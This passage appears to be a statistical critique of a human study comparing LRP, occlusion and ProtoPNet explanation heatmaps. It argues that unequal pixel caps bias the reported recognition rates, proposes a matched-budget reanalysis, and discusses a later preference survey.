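For images of 65,536 pixels, the minimum cap for LRP and occlusion is 6,554 pixels and the cap for ProtoPNet is 10,923. The ratio of the ProtoPNet cap to the minimum heatmap cap is 5 to 3 at any image size, but locating the 90% points depends on the image size. For the heatmaps, 6,500 pixels is 99% of the minimum cap.

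### How unequal caps could produce these results

The recognition curves include only the rounds in which the participant answered correctly. Dawoud and colleagues left out the others because the cap censors them. As a result, every curve ends at 100%, whether participants recognised most of the images or only a few. A small cap also lowers the 90% point, because no successful round can use more pixels than the cap allows.

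Suppose two methods rank pixels equally well, and the number of pixels people need is spread evenly between 0 and 12,000 for both. One method is capped at 6,554 pixels and the other at 10,923.

| | Cap of 6,554 | Cap of 10,923 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate | 55% | 91% |
| Mean pixels in successful rounds | 3,277 | 5,461 |
| 90% point of the successful rounds | 5,899 | 9,831 |

The two methods in the example are identical, but the one with the larger cap has a higher recognition rate, a higher mean and a later 90% point. ProtoPNet differs from LRP in the same three ways. The invented differences are larger than the real ones, so the example doesn't prove that the real methods are equally good. But the published results don't show that ProtoPNet is more recognisable but less efficient, because the caps alone can produce both differences.

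Including the failed rounds lowers the curves. LRP's recognition rate was 84%, and 90% of the successful rounds needed no more than about 6,500 pixels, so participants had succeeded in about 76% of all LRP rounds by that point. The same calculation gives 68% for occlusion at 6,500 pixels and 79% for ProtoPNet at 9,000.

It is also unclear how failed rounds enter the mean pixel counts, which Dawoud and colleagues introduce as covering all rounds. If the means cover only successes, we can add each failure at its cap, using 10% for every heatmap. LRP's mean then rises to about 3,850 pixels and occlusion's to about 4,000, so occlusion loses its small advantage over LRP. If the means already include failures at the cap, the successful rounds alone average about 2,720 pixels for LRP, 2,010 for occlusion and 3,810 for ProtoPNet. Occlusion would then look very efficient, but only in the three quarters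 of rounds where it succeeded.

### Later in pixels, earlier in time

If the 15 steps were equal in size, which the paper doesn't specify, each step added 437 pixels for LRP at its minimum cap and 728 for ProtoPNet. Dividing the mean pixel counts by these step sizes puts average recognition at step 7.6 for LRP (about 31 seconds) and step 6.4 for ProtoPNet (about 26 seconds). Participants therefore needed more pixels but less time with ProtoPNet. LRP's average step is slightly overestimated, because its steps were larger on photographs with large ClickMe areas. If the published means include failures, the averages for successful rounds are step 6.2 for LRP and step 5.2 for ProtoPNet, still about one step apart.

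Both results are consistent with the report by Dawoud and colleagues that participants on average recognised the class between the fourth and ninth steps. The results do not show which method chose better pixels, because the ProtoPNet participants received pixels faster.

The speed of the reveal also affects the penalty for a slow answer. If a participant recognises the object but takes one more step to answer, that adds 728 pixels for ProtoPNet but only 437 for LRP. A ProtoPNet answer at step 3 ties with an LRP answer at step 5 in the count of images won, since both have revealed 2,185 pixels. The count of images won is therefore biased against ProtoPNet, while the recognition rate is biased in its favour.

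Occlusion's 50 wins also look strange because its recognition rate was the lowest of the four. If the per-image averages leave out failures, a method can win an image that most participants never recognised with it. For example, if only two of ten participants recognise a photograph with occlusion, both at 1,000 pixels, and all ten recognise it with LRP at 2,000 pixels, occlusion wins.

Extra guesses are probably not an important source of bias. A blind guess among 17 classes is right about 6% of the time. ProtoPNet's participants made only 0.06 more tries per round than LRP's, so blind guessing on those extra tries would add less than half a percentage point to ProtoPNet's recognition rate.

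### Did the methods show the same regions?

Recognition rates may have been similar because the methods revealed similar parts of the image. Dawoud and colleagues tested this using the rank correlation between each method's map and the ClickMe map at the last step. LRP's correlation was usually weak but almost always positive, and it was strong in a few cases. For occlusion and ProtoPNet, the correlation was often zero or slightly negative.

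For comparison, Linsley and colleagues report in their ClickMe paper that two players' maps had an average correlation of 0.58 when they were of the same image and 0.18 when they were of different images. The second figure is above zero probably because people tend to paint near the middle of a picture. A correlation of zero is therefore lower than the average for two unrelated ClickMe maps. The comparison is rough because Linsley and colleagues blurred their maps first.

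A slightly negative correlation may mean more than it seems to. At the last step most pixels are still hidden, and if they all count as tied at zero, the correlation depends mainly on how much the two revealed areas overlap. Ignoring the order of the visible pixels, it is

$$\rho = \frac{o-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of the image that the two maps reveal and $o$ is the fraction that both reveal. Two maps that each reveal 10% and share no pixels have a correlation of only −0.11. With half of their pixels in common, it is 0.44. If ClickMe reveals 10% and ProtoPNet one sixth, the correlation is −0.15 with no overlap and 0.75 when the ClickMe area lies entirely inside ProtoPNet's. The larger cap thus also lowers the best correlation ProtoPNet can reach.

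By this formula, many of the occlusion and ProtoPNet maps shared few or no pixels with the regions people had painted, yet participants still recognised most of the images. Dawoud and colleagues are therefore probably right that shared pixels do not explain why the recognition rates are close. Photographs often contain several regions that would each identify the object, such as the head and the striped flank of a zebra.

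In most cases, the correlations changed little after about the ninth or tenth step. Any increase came mainly between the fourth and ninth steps, when participants on average recognised the class. This timing doesn't prove that overlap with ClickMe caused the recognition, because the revealed areas were also growing during those steps.

### Why ProtoPNet had the larger cap

Dawoud and colleagues chose one sixth to show a comparable number of object features with each method. An enlarged 7 by 7 map is blocky or fuzzy, so its top-ranked pixels can include a good deal of background. The researchers suggest that this also explains why participants recognized the object later with ProtoPNet, since the peak of the enlarged map may lie outside the object and participants then wait several steps before the object appears.

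Xu-Darme and colleagues showed that the problem is real when they tested enlarged maps. But if the aim is to compare how well methods rank pixels, a ranking that starts with background should do worse. Allowing ProtoPNet more pixels partly offsets the weakness the study was meant to measure. The reasoning also doesn't justify one sixth in particular, since an eighth or a fifth would fit it just as well.

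LRP had a display problem too. On some images, its maps of a ResNet-50 showed a grid-like pattern, which Dawoud and colleagues attribute to the network's skip connections (links that carry a signal past some layers). They reported the fault to the LRP software's developers. The pattern may have used up some of LRP's pixels, but LRP did not get a larger cap to compensate.

A larger cap is easier to defend in a comparison of finished displays, where the highlighted area is part of the design.

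### Are the methods nearly equivalent?

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the three methods give people a "nearly equivalent depth of understanding". Some of the results support a weaker claim, that all three methods often reveal enough for people to name an object from a list of 17 classes. With every method, participants recognised at least three quarters of the images, and the mean pixel counts correspond to only about 5% to 7% of the picture. The mean number of tries was also similar. The task didn't test whether people also understood the classifier.

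LRP and occlusion had the same cap on every photograph, which makes theirs the fairest comparison in the study. Participants recognised 84% of the images with LRP and 75% with occlusion, so occlusion failed about one and a half times as often. If each method had a quarter of the rounds, the 95% interval for this nine-point difference is about ±3.6 points. The true interval is wider because the answers aren't all independent, but the result is still evidence against the two methods being nearly equivalent.

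Occlusion's cap was never smaller than ClickMe's and was often larger, yet its recognition rate was six points lower. The extra pixels can't explain that result, so people probably chose better pixels than occlusion did. LRP's three-point lead over ClickMe is harder to interpret, since LRP's cap had a minimum of 10% and ClickMe's had none. On a photograph with a ClickMe area of 4%, participants shown LRP's pixels could eventually see two and a half times as many as those shown ClickMe's.

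The published figures allow only a rough comparison of ProtoPNet and LRP at 6,500 pixels. Participants had recognised about 79% of ProtoPNet rounds by 9,000 pixels, so the rate at 6,500 can't be higher than that. LRP's rate at 6,500 was about 76%. ProtoPNet's lead at this budget is therefore at most three or four points, and it disappears if at least one in 25 ProtoPNet rounds succeeded between 6,500 and 9,000 pixels.

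Probably more rounds than that succeeded between 6,500 and 9,000 pixels. About 9% of all ProtoPNet rounds succeeded in the last 1,900 pixels before the cap. Dawoud and colleagues describe the distribution as somewhat skewed towards early recognition, so successes per pixel should have been at least as frequent between 6,500 and 9,000 as in those last 1,900. That means at least 11% of rounds succeeded in this range and at most 68% succeeded by 6,500 pixels. ProtoPNet would then be about level with occlusion and eight percentage points behind LRP.

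This estimate relies on two approximate points from smoothed curves, so the eight-point gap is too uncertain to count as a finding. Participants in the LRP condition had also been looking for longer by the time they saw 6,500 pixels. Still, ProtoPNet's four-point lead in the headline rates could well reverse at a matched pixel budget.

### The reanalysis that would decide it

Dawoud and colleagues could resolve most of this with their existing data if they kept the image, method, participant, step and number of visible pixels for each answer.

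1. Use 10% of the image, or 6,554 pixels, as the common budget for LRP, occlusion and ProtoPNet.
2. Count a round as recognised only if the correct answer came at or below that budget. Keep every failed round in the total.
3. Compare LRP and ProtoPNet image by image, with bootstrap intervals, and repeat the comparison at smaller budgets such as 2.5% and 5%.

All three methods reached 10% of the pixels on every photograph, so the first comparison can include every image. ClickMe has to be analyzed separately because its maps often ended before 10%. If ProtoPNet's steps were equal in size, it reached exactly 10% at step 9, and the new analysis would mostly mean ignoring its last six steps.

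Viewing time would still differ. Participants using ProtoPNet saw 6,554 pixels after nine steps, or 36 seconds, while those using LRP saw that many after 60 seconds, at the minimum cap. A second comparison should therefore use the answers after 36 seconds, when LRP had revealed only 3,932 pixels on most of the images concerned. The first comparison is biased toward LRP because it allows more viewing time, and the second toward ProtoPNet because it shows more pixels.

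The result is strong evidence for ProtoPNet if it leads at equal pixel counts despite the shorter viewing time, and for LRP if it leads after 36 seconds with fewer pixels. In the remaining case, LRP leads at equal pixel counts and ProtoPNet leads at equal times, so the data can't show which method is better and a new experiment is necessary.

Photographs with ClickMe areas close to one sixth offer another check. For areas between 15% and 18%, the caps for LRP and ProtoPNet differ by about a tenth or less, so the pixel counts and viewing times nearly match. There may be few such photographs, and most probably show large objects, but a matching result would support the main reanalysis.

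A new experiment would not have to be large. Repeating about 960 ProtoPNet rounds with LRP's caps would take at most 16 hours of viewing, or under 13 minutes for each of 76 people. In an earlier comparison of ClickMe with saliency maps, Linsley and colleagues gave both maps the same total number of pixels on each image and processed them so that both revealed connected regions. However, neither a reanalysis nor a repeat would remove the difference between the classifiers, because ProtoPNet explains its own network's decisions.

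### The authors' caveats and a later survey

Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge that they left out negative relevance, which might help people understand what counted against a class, and suggest showing it in a separate window. They also acknowledge reducing ProtoPNet's explanation to a location, and recommend that future studies compare its full explanation with other methods that explain concepts. One candidate is Concept Relevance Propagation, an extension of LRP that also identifies which neurons a decision relied on.

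Their third caveat is that small budgets can hide "Clever Hans" behaviour, in which a classifier relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes networks that consistently misclassified people wearing neckties as not smiling. If such a network's heatmap ranked the mouth first and the tie further down, a reveal that stopped at 10% might show only the mouth, in which case participants would do well and nobody would notice the tie.

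No later version of the 2023 study with equal caps seems to have appeared. The closest newer comparison is a survey by Zofia Frackowiak, which Stefanowski summarises. It compared ProtoPNet with RISE and with ACE, a method for finding recurring visual concepts. For each photograph of a well-known animal, respondents saw up to six unnamed explanations and could choose up to two as the best. Frackowiak redrew all the explanations in one style after the different graphic styles confused people in a pilot.

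In 148 completed surveys, ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ProtoPNet's lead was largest for the zebra, panda and tiger, while ACE won for the bison. Respondents with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, and those without it preferred ACE. But the survey measured preference, and drawing the explanations in the same style doesn't make their highlighted regions equal in area. ProtoPNet may have won because its regions were better or because people liked their size, so the survey doesn't answer the question left unanswered by the unequal caps in 2023.
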